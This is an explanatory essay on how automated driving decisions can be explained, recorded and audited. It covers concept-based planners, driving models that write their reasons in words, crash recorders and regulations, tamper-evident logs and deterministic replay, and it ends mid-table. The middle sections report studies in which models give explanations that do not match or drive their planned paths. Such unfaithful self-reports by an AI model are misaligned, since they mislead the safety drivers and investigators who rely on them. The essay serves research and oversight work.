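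A safety driver who knows that the planner has trouble with cyclists may slow down earlier, but a driver who looks at the display for two seconds at 50 km/h travels 28 metres without watching the road. The Rundown notes that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities, that the team tested only one type of planner in a limited number of situations, and that nobody has yet shown a reduction in crashes. Researchers could test whether the display helps by giving it to half of a group of safety drivers and comparing how often each half took over too late. Late takeovers are rare, like crashes in driverless fleets, so the study would need a great deal of driving or a simulator programmed to produce faults.

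### What the labels may leave out

The last layer uses only the concept values, so anything that affects the car's choice must pass through them. The developers can't name everything that matters on a road, and MIT News mentions a larger set of concepts as future work. Information without its own concept is therefore either lost or encoded under another concept's name.

This is possible because a concept value is a number with many digits. Suppose the last layer multiplies the value of "close to cyclist" by −20 when it scores a path. If the value rises from 0.80 to 0.81, the score falls by 0.20. That is more than the 0.15 that separated following from passing in the first example of the cyclist. During training, the network could come to use this one percentage point to signal an oncoming van. The driver would see "80%" turn into "81%" and think nothing of it, although the van had just changed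 the car's choice. (The numbers are invented.)

Researchers call this concept leakage, and *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) covers it as a common vulnerability of such models. CW-Net's results give some reason to suspect it. Tomov says CW-Net drives about as well as leading planning algorithms, but The Rundown notes that its validation results show errors in recognising concepts. If the last layer received only the named concepts, such errors would probably make the driving worse. This isn't proof, because the errors may matter little for most choices.

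The developers can reply that the displayed values determine the choice whether or not the classifier is right about the road. Tomov writes that if the car brakes, a given concept triggered the braking. Kenny told MIT News that causal faithfulness "provides certain guarantees around the explanations". A wrong value can even be the most useful, because it exposes a mistake in the planner, as in the cone case.

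That reply is right about the numbers, but their names may be inaccurate. In the cone case, the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" evidently contributed to the stop. The planner may have treated the scene as one with a stopped vehicle in it, or the value may have also come to stand for something else, such as a stretch of road where cars in the training data often stopped. The driver could predict the next stop either way, but an engineer would repair these two faults differently.

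An engineer could look for leakage by rounding every concept value to 0 or 1 before the last layer uses it. If the car then drove much worse, it must have been using the digits that rounding removed. Some of that use may be legitimate, since 0.55 and 0.95 express different degrees of certainty about a cyclist. The test would show how much information the concept values carry beyond a yes or no, but the engineer would still have to find out what that information is.

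### Cars that give their reasons in words

Several recent driving models generate sentences, which take less practice to read than concept values. These models, called vision-language-action models, take in camera images and output both text and a trajectory. They include NVIDIA's Alpamayo and two models from academic groups, AutoVLA and ORION. Waymo has published a research model called EMMA that combines language and planning, and the British company Wayve has built one called LINGO-2.

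Many of these models produce the text before the trajectory, so the text looks like the reasoning that led to the trajectory. But developers usually train the model to produce text that resembles good explanations and a trajectory that resembles good driving. A model can succeed at both without using the text to choose the trajectory.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which improves the driving but need not be faithful. Generating text might make a car drive better even if the sentence on the screen gives the wrong reason, for instance because the model performs more computation before it outputs a path.

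A tester can directly check whether the path depends on the text by changing the text and having the model compute the path again. Suppose the model writes "follow the cyclist because a van is approaching" and outputs a path that stays behind the bicycle. The tester replaces the sentence with "pass the cyclist because the road is clear" and keeps the camera images, the car's recent movement and the random seed the same. If the car now pulls out, the path depended on the text. If it still stays behind the cyclist, something other than the text kept it there.

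### Swapping in the wrong decision

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained several models on about 50,000 examples of real driving. The models received camera images and a short text with the car's speed, past positions and route, then produced their reasoning and a path for the next three seconds.

The team replaced the driving decision in the model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another situation. The planning score hardly changed. It fell from 92.56 to 92.39 out of 100 when measured against recorded human drives, and from 92.38 to 92.17 in a simulation where the car followed its own plan.

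Replacing the camera images with a contradictory scene had just as little effect, with scores of 92.36 and 92.27. A model trained without images or reasoning did slightly better than the full model, at 92.92 and 92.54. When the team instead removed the text about speed, past positions and route from the training, the scores fell to 54.56 and 79.19. The models wrote sensible explanations, but they had apparently learned to continue the car's existing movement.

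The test may partly explain this result. Over three seconds, most cars keep doing what they were doing, so a model can score well on many scenes without using any information from them. The scores also measure the quality of the path, and a different path can be equally good, so swapping the decision may have changed the car's path more than the scores show.

In another test, whose result is harder to dismiss, the team mirrored the sideways part of the car's past movement, so that a car that had been drifting left seemed to have been drifting right. The planned manoeuvre switched sides too, but the text still gave a correct justification for the original one. They found this contradiction in every sample they inspected from one of their models.

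The effect also appeared in a larger model. Song and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, without extra training, a false sideways speed equal to a tenth of the car's speed. Its planned endpoint moved by 2.55 metres on average, about 1.35 times as far as the false movement alone would have carried the car. Its text still correctly described the car as going straight.

### How far the path moves

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, measured the change in the path itself. They tested AutoVLA, ORION and two versions of Alpamayo as their developers released them. For each scene, they kept the images fixed and edited the model's own text in five ways: deleting it, replacing it with meaningless filler, inserting a decision from another scene, having a language model rewrite the decision into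 a different one, and negating the decision with a fixed template.

A model may react to any change in wording, even if the meaning stays the same. The team therefore also tried a paraphrase of each text and subtracted its effect:

Effect of an edit = distance(edited path, original path) − distance(paraphrased path, original path)

The distance is the average over all points of the path. For comparison, the team blanked the cameras and measured how far the path moved. For Alpamayo 1.5, rewriting the decision moved the path 0.64 metres more than paraphrasing it did, and blanking the cameras moved it 3.28 metres. The rewrite therefore had about 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras.

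| Effect as a share of blanking the cameras | Alpamayo 1.5 | Alpamayo-R1 | AutoVLA | ORION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text deleted | 0% | 7% | 26% | 7% |
| Filler instead of text | 3% | 1% | 17% | 8% |
| Decision from another scene | 14% | 2% | 4% | 1% |
| Decision rewritten | 19% | 15% | 10% | −1% |
| Decision negated | 18% | 3% | 1% | 4% |

(ORION's figures come from a different set of scenes. The −1% means that the rewrite moved the path slightly less than a paraphrase did.)

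AutoVLA and ORION reacted most when the text was missing or meaningless, and much less to changes in what it said. For ORION, a sentence recommending a different manoeuvre had no more effect than a paraphrase. Only Alpamayo 1.5 responded consistently to changes in meaning, and it barely reacted when the text was removed. Its developers had trained it further with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, whereas the tested version of Alpamayo-R1 had learned only from examples. The extra training may have made the path follow the text more closely, but two models are weak evidence for this.

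The text seems to influence the path but not determine it. The 19% effect is not negligible, since rewriting the decision moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's path by 2.1 metres on average, more than half the width of a typical lane. But a car that pulled out and accelerated at 1 m/s² would be about 20 metres further along after 6.4 seconds than one that stayed behind the cyclist.

It is not always bad for a model to depart from its text. If the text says the road is clear but the cameras show a van, the car should respond to the van. A planner that always followed the text would be easier to explain, but it would also repeat every mistake in the text.

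### Words that match the path without steering it

An explanation can name the right cause even if the sentence doesn't affect the car's path. Suppose the network detects the van, and this makes it both stay behind the cyclist and write "a van is approaching". Editing the sentence wouldn't change the path, even though the van was the reason for it. The editing test therefore shows whether the text affects the path, and a low result doesn't prove the text is false.

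AutoVLA's text may predict the car's path without explaining it. Manalu and colleagues took every scene in which a model's text announced a move to the left or right and checked which side the path ended on. AutoVLA's path matched its text in 187 of 202 scenes in one dataset and 66 of 74 in the other. But changing the announced decision moved the path very little. The text and the path probably both followed from the same inputs, which included a driving instruction. A safety driver could use AutoVLA's text to predict where the car would go, but shouldn't assume it explains why.

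Alpamayo shows nearly the reverse. Alpamayo 1.5 reacted most consistently to edited decisions, but its path ended on the announced side in only 71 of 155 scenes. For Alpamayo-R1, the figure was 59 of 121. Both results are about what a coin toss would give. In Alpamayo 1.5, the typical endpoints for "left" and "right" were one centimetre apart. The measure may somewhat understate agreement for small manoeuvres, since a slight move to the left on a right-hand bend still ends on the right. But a safety driver who reads "nudge left" needs to know which way the car will go, and the sentence gives them almost no information about that.

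To check whether the objects named in the text matter, the team removed them from the camera images with an editing tool and reran the models. They did this for 157 objects with Alpamayo 1.5, 164 with Alpamayo-R1 and 104 with AutoVLA. The new texts no longer mentioned the missing objects, so the explanations do depend on what the images show. However, the paths didn't always match the new texts. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 originally moved right because of a stopped truck. With the truck removed, its text described a move to the left because of another vehicle, but the path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues don't report how often such contradictions occur.

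In *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), Priyadershi and Frtunikj offer some evidence on the other side. They disturbed Alpamayo-R1's sensor inputs and found that its trajectory changed 5.3 times as much when the stated reason also changed. That could mean that the reason steers the trajectory, or that the more serious disturbances changed both. Even in the second case, a sudden change in the stated reason would be a useful warning that the trajectory may have changed too.

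### Whether the models know what matters

A sentence can also fail because the model gets the scene wrong. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the objects a camera can see by their effect on the car. An active object is one without which the car would behave differently, like a cyclist ahead. A dormant object has no effect now but could have one within half a second, like a pedestrian about to step off the kerb. A distractor is irrelevant, like a van parked well away from the lane.

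The team wrote 7,285 questions about such scenes and put them to ten driving models and three general-purpose ones. The best model answered 70.6% correctly. Guessing would get about 46%, since most questions had two possible answers and the rest had four. Four of the 13 models did worse than chance. Driving models scored 2 to 34 percentage points lower than the general-purpose models with the same language component, so learning to drive seems to have made them worse at explaining a scene.

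The team also asked the models to plan a path for a changed situation, for example with a red light instead of a green one. Most either overreacted or planned almost the same path as before. Models that answered the questions well were no better at planning. With so few models, the team could easily have missed a weak connection, and the reference paths were constructed by language models and checked by software and people. Still, an expert can't infer from a model's good answer about a red light that the car would stop at one.

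### Training for truthful explanations

Foutter and colleagues studied how reinforcement learning affects Alpamayo's explanations. An annotator compared 200 pairs of responses, each with one from before the training and one from after. The later version often planned better paths even when its explanation was unchanged or worse, so rewarding good driving doesn't reliably improve the explanations.

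The team then trained a separate model, a critic called Pinocchio, to check whether the description matches the camera images, the justification follows from the description, the decision follows from the justification, and the path both carries out the decision and fits the justification. They used the critic's output as a reward in training. By their measure, this improved faithfulness by 18% over training only for accurate paths and by 4% over training that also rewarded agreement between reasoning and action. In scenes artificially altered to include rare hazards, the new model responded 1.6 times as strongly as a leading model, and its ordinary driving remained competitive.

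Foutter and colleagues also prove that such a critic can't establish whether a path resulted from the stated steps. If it did, the steps must be consistent, but they can be consistent even if it didn't, just as a pupil can copy the answer to a sum and then write a flawless derivation above it. A model trained to satisfy the critic might learn to reason its way to a path, or just to write better derivations. To tell which, someone still has to change a step and see whether the path changes.

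A computer could compare the text with the trajectory faster than a safety driver can. *Drive the Thoughts* examines this kind of monitoring during the drive. One difficulty is that the text refers to things in the scene, as in "passing a truck", whereas the trajectory is a list of coordinates. False alarms would also be a problem. If the monitor wrongly flagged one plan in 1,000, a car that plans ten times a second would produce 36 false alarms an hour. To reduce these, the monitor could wait until ten plans in a row contradicted the text, but at 50 km/h the car would travel almost 14 metres before it alerted the driver.

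## What vehicles record and who can read it

After a crash, investigators have to work with whatever the car stored, which may include three kinds of record. An event data recorder covers only the seconds around the crash. A data storage system for automated driving, which regulators call a DSSAD, records when the software was driving and when it asked a person to take over. The developer's full log can hold everything from camera images to the planner's scores. Law and technical standards specify much of what goes into the first two, but developers mostly decide what goes into the full log.

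### Three records of the same collision

| | Event data recorder | DSSAD | Developer's full log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Speed, braking, throttle | Automation on or off, takeover requests, emergency manoeuvres, collisions | Sensor data, detected objects, forecasts, candidate paths, scores, commands |
| Duration | 5 seconds before a crash (20 in newer US cars) | Months of events | Whatever the company chooses |
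| Sampling rate | 2 readings a second (10 in newer US cars) | One entry per event | Up to the full rate of each sensor and of the planner |
| Question about the cyclist | How fast was the car going, and did it brake? | Was the software driving? | Did the software detect the cyclist, and why did it choose to pass? |

According to *Event Data Recorders* (2026), by the American road safety regulator NHTSA, the recorder is meant to help investigators understand how a car moved just before a crash. If it takes two readings a second, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers seven metres between readings. If the car pulled out to overtake eight seconds before it hit the cyclist, a five-second record would begin in the middle of the manoeuvre. The record might not show the steering either, because American rules don't require manufacturers to record it. A twenty-second record with ten readings a second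 would cover the whole manoeuvre, with 1.4 metres between readings.

If an insurer disputes whether a person or the software was in control, a DSSAD (data storage system for automated driving) can settle the question. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, from the British transport research company TRL, adds that a log of lights, signals and braking helps investigators understand how the car interacted with other road users, such as whether it signalled before pulling out.

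*IWG on EDRs/DSSAD* (Doherty, 2021) gives these systems a more ambitious purpose, which includes establishing the cause of any crash. Doherty co-chaired the United Nations group that drafts the rules for them. But suppose a car hits a cyclist and its DSSAD contains two entries: automated driving on at 14:02:07, and collision at 14:31:40. The entries would be the same whether the software missed the cyclist, wrongly predicted that the cyclist would move aside, or accepted too small a gap.

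Investigators would need the full log to tell these faults apart. SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) recommends a minimum set of data for such cases, because the driving software "could be the only witness of a collision event". SAE is an engineering association, and manufacturers don't have to follow its recommendation.

### A collision too light to record

An event data recorder might store nothing at all about the cyclist. Under the American rule, it has to save data when the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or when an airbag or similar restraint deploys. Suppose the car weighs 1,800 kg, the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg, and the car is 30 km/h faster. Even if it hits them squarely and pushes them along, its own speed changes by only

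90 / (1,800 + 90) × 30 ≈ 1.4 km/h

A glancing blow to a cyclist would change the car's speed less than a direct hit. The cyclist could be badly hurt without triggering the recorder, because its designers were thinking mainly of the people inside the car. The UN's version of the rule adds a trigger for devices that protect pedestrians, such as a pop-up bonnet, but this helps only if the car has such a device and it activates.

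The other two records may also depend on the car detecting the collision. A DSSAD can't log an impact the car didn't detect, although its entries would still show that the software was driving. If the company saves its full log only after the car detects a collision, the car may overwrite the evidence of one it missed, as in the Molly problem.

### What it would cost to store everything

A company could avoid this by keeping all the data. The storage needed can be estimated from the modest sensor set in *On Road Evaluation Sensing System and Guidance*, which Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme, uses to evaluate cars on the road. The set has four cameras that record 20 to 30 images a second, normally at 1,280 by 720 pixels, and a lidar with 128 beams that rotates ten times a second.

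At three bytes per pixel, an image takes up 2.8 megabytes, so four cameras at 30 images a second produce about 330 megabytes a second. If the lidar measures 1,800 directions per beam in each rotation and stores 16 bytes per point, it adds another 37 megabytes a second. Together, the cameras and lidar produce 1.3 terabytes an hour. A robotaxi usually has more sensors than this.

The internal states of a large network take up even more space. Suppose the network has 36 layers, splits its input into 3,000 pieces, and computes 4,096 two-byte numbers for each piece in each layer. One pass produces 885 megabytes, and ten passes a second produce 32 terabytes an hour.

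The important states are much smaller for a planner that scores separate candidates. A hundred candidate paths, each with 64 points and ten cost terms, take up about 55 kilobytes per plan, or 2 gigabytes an hour. The table assumes 1,000 cars that each drive 16 hours a day, and storage at two cents per gigabyte per month.

| Stored data | Per car and hour | Whole fleet, one day | Monthly cost of keeping that day |
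|---|---|---|---|
| Raw camera and lidar data | 1.3 TB | 21,000 TB | $420,000 |
| Camera images compressed to a hundredth | 12 GB | 190 TB | $3,800 |
| All network states | 32 TB | 510,000 TB | $10 million |
| Candidate paths and their costs | 2 GB | 32 TB | $640 |

A company that kept a full year of raw sensor data would be paying about $150 million a month to store it by the end of that year. Transmission is also a problem, because a car with a mobile connection of 50 megabits a second would need more than five weeks to upload the data from one day's driving.

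Storage costs therefore justify not keeping every network state, but they don't justify discarding the planner's scores. The company can also hold raw data temporarily and save only the minutes around an unusual event. Two minutes from these sensors take up 44 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary memory card. Compressed video is cheap enough to keep for longer, but compression changes the pixels slightly, so software rerun on it may choose differently when a decision is close. An end-to-end model has no short list of scores to save, so it is cheaper to store the inputs, the random seed and the software version, and to recompute the network's states when somebody needs them.

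In response to new UN rules, CLEPA, the European suppliers' association, warns in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that requirements to keep non-essential data would needlessly raise cloud storage costs. This objection is reasonable for raw data from whole fleets but less convincing for short clips, since 14 seconds of compressed video from four cameras take up about 46 megabytes.

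### American rules on recording and reporting

The American rule on event data recorders specifies what a recorder must store, but doesn't require a car to have one. Manufacturers fit them in an estimated 99% of new cars. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) extended the record from five seconds at two readings a second to 20 seconds at ten a second. The change was due to apply to all new cars with recorders from September 2027, but manufacturers objected, and in May 2026 the agency postponed it. As of December 2026, a new car can still comply with the old five-second requirement. A quarter of each large manufacturer's cars must meet the new requirement from September 2028, and all of them from September 2031. Small manufacturers have until 2032.

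Manufacturers argued that they would need more memory and larger capacitors. The recorder holds the latest readings in temporary memory and has to copy them to permanent memory after a crash, when it may have to rely on a capacitor because the car has lost power. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, replied that the change needed only minor software updates and a little more memory. Recording 20 two-byte measurements ten times a second for 20 seconds produces only 8 kilobytes of data. Backup power is a more plausible difficulty, because a larger capacitor can require a new circuit board and housing. NHTSA estimated that the delay would save the industry between $36 million and $90 million.

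NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) separately requires companies to report crashes. A company must report within five days of learning that a car has hit a cyclist, if the automated driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. The same deadline applies to crashes that involve a death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment or a car that has to be towed. Less serious crashes go into monthly reports if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, or if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. A company can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day for late or untruthful reports. The order runs until April 2028.

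The report on the cyclist would include how the car was moving before the crash, whether the automation was on, what data are available, and a written narrative. The company doesn't have to attach its log or explain the planner's choice. It doesn't have to look for more information either, but it must update the report if it learns something new. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that companies differ widely in what their cars record and transmit, so a company with good data may report more crashes than one that never learns of its crashes.

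### The UN rules and IEEE 1616.1

UN Regulation 157 has required a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) since 2021 in cars with automated lane-keeping systems, which can drive on motorways while the driver does something else. The DSSAD must record when the lane-keeping system is switched on or off, when it prompts the driver to take over, when an emergency manoeuvre starts and ends, and when the car detects a collision or a serious failure. Each entry has a date, a time accurate to within a second and, where relevant, a reason such as "driver braked". The memory must hold at least 2,500 entries, which should cover about six months. The regulation allows these systems only on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, so these records would not help in the cyclist's case.

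A newer regulation would cover automated driving systems more generally, including those on ordinary streets. UN News (2026) reported that the UN's vehicle forum adopted it in June and that it requires cars to store safety-relevant data and make them available for oversight. It is not yet in force. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object to the regulation, which will probably become Regulation 185. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

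GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, a summary on a website that tracks vehicle regulation, describes what the UN's experts want these systems to store. Besides time-stamped events, they want continuous measurements from around the time of a collision, including the car's movement and sensor data. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they also agreed to require camera images from seven seconds before to seven seconds after the triggering event. These images could show whether the cyclist was visible and how much room the car left.

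Autonomous Vehicle Tech Expo's *DSSAD image resolution for ADS incident investigation* (2026) predicts that the visual record will consist mainly of camera images, because fuller sensor data would take up too much space. It describes the resolution those images need as an open question. In an image 1,280 pixels wide that covers 90 degrees, a cyclist 60 cm wide and 30 metres ahead is only about 13 pixels across. At half that resolution, an investigator might not be able to tell which way the cyclist was looking.

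The same experts approved definitions for detected objects in February 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026). If cars have to store these objects, investigators could see whether the software had detected the cyclist. The group postponed a decision on event data recorders in automated cars until it has examined their overlap with the DSSAD, and it hasn't settled whether the storage must survive a fire. GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA* gives March 2027 and November 2028 as the dates for the next two sets of recorder rules.

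These UN regulations don't apply in the United States, which takes part in a parallel UN agreement. That agreement has its own text on automated driving, but NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country must first take the text through its national procedure and can decide not to adopt it.

IEEE 1616.1-2023 is a voluntary technical standard for the DSSAD. An IEEE group told NHTSA that the standard distinguishes human from machine driving and locks the data with encrypted digital keys. The group wanted the agency to make the standard part of the American recorder rule and to keep the 2027 deadline, but the agency postponed the deadline.

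None of these rules explicitly requires a car to store the planner's candidate paths and scores or the internal states of its networks. The American recorder rule covers how the car moved, the reporting order covers what the company knows, and Regulation 157 covers who was driving. The UN experts' list for the newer regulation is the most extensive, but it describes what happened around the car and what the car did. A manufacturer could comply with all of them and still be unable to explain why its car passed the cyclist. The manufacturer would then fall short of IEEE 7001's level 4 for investigators, which calls for the reasons behind decisions.

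### Who may read the data

In the United States, the Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes the data in an event data recorder the property of the car's owner or lessee. Others need the owner's or lessee's consent or a court's permission, with a few exceptions. Federal safety investigators may retrieve the data without either, as long as they don't disclose personal information. Emergency services may use the data to arrange medical help, and researchers may use it to study traffic safety if they keep people anonymous.

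The law protects drivers from insurers and police officers who might otherwise plug in a reader and copy the data. It works less well for someone hit by a robotaxi, because the car's owner is usually the company whose software is under suspicion. The injured person would have to ask that company for the data or go to court.

The act also covers only the event data recorder, so federal investigators have to rely on other powers to get the full log. NHTSA, for example, can order a company to file reports and answer specific questions. It can therefore demand the planner's scores if the company has them, but it can't recover scores that the car never stored.

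The UN guidance would give drivers direct access to a small part of the DSSAD. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the car's display should show when the automation was switched on and off, with access to exact times limited for data protection. The rest must be retrievable through an interface that follows a public standard, so investigators wouldn't depend on the manufacturer's own reader.

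Privacy also affects what vehicles record. UN Regulation 160 does not require event data recorders to store location, driver information, or the date and time of a crash. A stolen record without these details is harder to connect to a person, but an investigator can't tell from it alone when the crash happened. Regulation 157 partly solves this problem by requiring the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) to record when the event data recorder was triggered.

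Camera images are more intrusive, since they show passers-by who never agreed to be recorded. Storing fourteen seconds around a collision seems easy to justify, but a company that stored all its video would have a record of where thousands of people went each day. Carmakers also have a commercial interest. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most manufacturers in the American market, objected that the parallel UN text could endanger individual privacy and confidential business information.

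### Tesla's crash reports and the Benavides case

NHTSA publishes the crash reports, but companies may ask it to withhold three items: the version of the automation, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of the crash. Tesla long asked for redactions in its robotaxi reports, so readers could see that a crash had happened but not Tesla's account of how it happened.

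The crash narratives became public in May 2026. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, citing TechCrunch, says that remote operators were driving in at least two of the crashes. In July 2025 an operator took over a car in Austin, sped up, and drove over a kerb into a metal fence. In January 2026 another hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph. Anyone who had counted both as failures of the driving software would have been wrong about who was driving, which is the most basic fact a DSSAD is supposed to establish.

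Tesla hid the fact that a person had driven into a fence, but disclosing it doesn't seem to reveal a trade secret. Companies may have better reasons to withhold other details, such as how a planner weighs risks, and the order requires them to limit their requests to those. Even an unredacted narrative is only the company's summary, and outsiders can't check it against the log.

*Benavides v. Tesla* shows what can happen when only the company holds the data. In 2019 a Tesla ran through a T-junction in Florida and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside a parked car. The driver was using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that requires constant attention. Within minutes of the crash, the car sent Tesla a package of data, including video, and marked its own copy for deletion. Tesla later said that it couldn't find the package. An expert for the plaintiffs then recovered data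 from the car's computer showing that the upload had happened. Tesla called its handling of the data a mistake and denied hiding anything.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for the crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million. The claims concerned Autopilot's design and warnings, so the verdict doesn't show how much the dispute over data influenced the jury. An expert needed physical access to the car's computer to show that the record existed. If the computer's memory had burned, the plaintiffs might never have been able to prove it.

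### How to tell whether someone changed the log

An investigator who does receive a log has to know that nobody has edited it. A cryptographic hash helps with this. It is a short code computed from a piece of data in such a way that any change to the data almost certainly gives a different code, and nobody can feasibly construct other data with the same code. In a chained log, each hash also covers the one before it:

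hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ)

In a toy version, the code starts at 0, and each new code is three times the previous code plus the new record, keeping only the remainder after division by 97. The car records a speed of 30 km/h, then a gap to the cyclist of 8 decimetres, then a speed of 31 km/h.

| | After record 1 | After record 2 | After record 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original log: 30, 8, 31 | 30 | 1 | 34 |
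| Gap changed later: 30, 15, 31 | 30 | 8 | 55 |
| Gap never recorded: 30, 31 | 30 | 24 | – |

If someone later changes the gap from 8 to 15 to make the pass look safer, the last code becomes 55 instead of 34. (Anyone could cheat this toy version with simple arithmetic, which real hash functions are designed to prevent.)

The investigator must already know that the last code should be 34. A company that controls the whole log could change the gap, recompute every later hash, and hand over a chain with no visible errors. The checksum in Winfield's draft standard has the same weakness. To prevent this, the car can regularly send its latest hash to an outside body, such as a regulator or an insurer. A hash takes up only 32 bytes and doesn't endanger privacy, because it reveals nothing useful about the trip. In a case like Benavides, the outside body could also have confirmed that a record existed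 if the car had sent it a hash of the crash data.

Hashes can't reveal what the car never recorded. In the last row of the table, the software didn't store the gap, and the car sent out the code 24. The investigator recomputes the code and also gets 24, so the codes match. They also match if the perception network misses the cyclist, or if the manufacturer decides not to log the planner's scores.

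Numbering records and writing them at fixed intervals would make some omissions visible. If a car must write ten records a second and only seven exist for a given second, an investigator knows that three are missing. But a record can be written on time and still lack the scores it should contain. To prevent that, a regulator would have to specify which fields a car must fill in and test that it does so before approving it.

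## Replaying a recorded decision and testing what caused it

An authentic log may record that a car decided to pass a cyclist but not why. Engineers can replay the decision by running the software again on the logged data to reproduce what it computed. If the replay succeeds, they can inspect quantities that the car computed but never stored. They can also change one input and see whether the car would have decided differently.

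### What a replay needs

Suppose the car decided to pass at 14:31:36 and clipped the cyclist four seconds later. To replay the decision, an engineer installs the software release the car was running, with the same settings and the same neural network weights, which are the numbers the network learned in training. They also restore the software's internal state from just before the decision, including the objects it was tracking and the path it had last chosen.

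The engineer then feeds in the logged inputs in the order the software read them. Whenever the software would generate a random number or read the clock, it receives the logged value instead. At the end, the engineer compares the recomputed path with the logged path. If they don't match, something was missing or wrong.

| Missing item | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Software release | The engineer tests different software and may find no fault because an update has removed it |
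| Model weights | The code runs, but the network detects or scores things differently |
| Internal state | The software treats the cyclist as a new object and has no earlier positions from which to estimate a speed |
| Part of the sensor data | The engineer has to guess what the sensors picked up |
| Order of the inputs | The planner may work with an older position of the cyclist |
| Random values | A model such as Alpamayo may produce a different path from the same images |
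| Timings | A planner with a time limit may check more or fewer candidate paths than it did on the road |

The order of the inputs alone can ruin a replay, as it did when Huai and colleagues first re-ran Apollo's planner.

Restoring the internal state for a replay is a problem for any machine that overwrites its log. *Availability Guarantee for Deterministic Replay Starting Points in Real-Time Systems* describes what such a machine has to record: every task switch, interrupt and input, and, from time to time, the state of each task. A replay can start only from a saved state, and the log must be complete from that point on. If a car saves its state once a minute but keeps only the last 30 seconds of its log, engineers will have no starting point for half of all crashes.

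Replay can work on large industrial systems. In *Replay Debugging of Complex Real-Time Systems*, Sundmark, Thane and colleagues (2003) replayed the software of a full-scale control system for industrial robots and found the recording overhead acceptable.

### How rr repeats an unrepeatable run

Engineers can replay a program exactly even if it isn't deterministic. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes how the debugging tool rr, which began at Mozilla, does this by relying on the fact that processors are mostly deterministic.

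Two runs of a program that reads the clock, draws a random number and waits for a message will probably turn out differently. The processor adds and compares numbers the same way each time, so the runs can differ only if something from outside the calculation differs. rr records the clock reading, the random number and the message. During the replay, it gives the program these recorded values instead of using the real clock and network.

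Timing is also an input, because a program may have several threads (sequences of instructions that can run side by side), and the result can depend on exactly when the computer switches between them. rr therefore runs one thread at a time and records each switch. It marks the moment by recording how many conditional branches (points where the program takes one of two routes) the processor has completed, along with the values the processor is working with. During replay, rr switches threads at the same point.

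*OmniLink* (2026), a method for testing programs that do many things at once, uses rr to replay runs with deliberately random behaviour. The replay repeats the same random choices and time stamps, so engineers can pause at any operation and read values that the original log didn't contain. rr can't reproduce faults that arise when changes to memory reach different processor cores in different orders, because it never runs two threads at once.

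A car could not drive with its software running under rr. O'Callahan and colleagues report that rr less than doubles the running time of programs that do little in parallel but greatly slows highly parallel ones. It also blocks direct access to the graphics chip, where driving networks usually run. Engineers can still apply the same principle in less detail by recording random seeds and the messages between programs, instead of every result the operating system returns.

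Even then, the log may be large. *Lightweight Record-and-Replay for Intermittent Tests Failures* (2019) criticizes the size of rr's logs, whereas O'Callahan and colleagues found that storage was no problem in practice. Many ordinary programs get most of their input from files already on the disk, which rr can link to instead of copying. A car's cameras constantly produce new data, so the criticism is more relevant to driving.

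### A fixed world and a reacting one

In a replay, the cyclist and the van move exactly as they did in the recording. This works as long as the software also behaves as it did then. But suppose an engineer corrects an input, and the car now brakes at 3 m/s² instead of passing. After a tenth of a second it is 1.5 cm behind its recorded position, which hardly matters. After two seconds it is six metres behind, but the logged images still show the view from beside the cyclist.

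A test with the world fixed can therefore show what the car would have decided at 14:31:36, but not whether it would have hit the cyclist at 14:31:40. To test that, engineers need a simulation in which other road users react, and someone has to supply a model of those reactions, including whether the cyclist would have looked round, wobbled or moved towards the kerb.

If engineers run 1,000 simulations with different plausible reactions from the cyclist, and the braking car hits the cyclist in 20 of them, they can say that braking would very probably have prevented the collision, provided their model of cyclists is right. This is an estimate rather than a reconstruction, because there is no record of how that cyclist would have reacted to a braking car. Engineers therefore can't check the result against the log, as they can with a replay. Waymo has simulated fatal crashes with its software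 in place of the drivers, and those results are estimates for the same reason.

### Three changes to one decision

A counterfactual test changes one recorded input or internal state and computes whether the decision would have changed. Suppose the planner passes only if it expects to be back in its lane at least two seconds before the van arrives. The van is four seconds away, and the car, at 50 km/h, has to gain 20 metres on the cyclist:

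Spare time = 4 s − 20 m / (car's speed − cyclist's speed)

The log contains two errors. It lists the cyclist as a pedestrian, and it gives a speed of 10 km/h, although the camera images show that the cyclist was riding at 20. The engineer first replays the decision unchanged, to check that it comes out as it did on the road, and then makes one change at a time. (The numbers are invented. The planner adds a metre to the distance for a bicycle because it is longer than a pedestrian.)

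| Change | Spare time | Required | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 s | 2.0 s | Pass |
| Class: pedestrian to cyclist | 2.1 s | 2.0 s | Pass |
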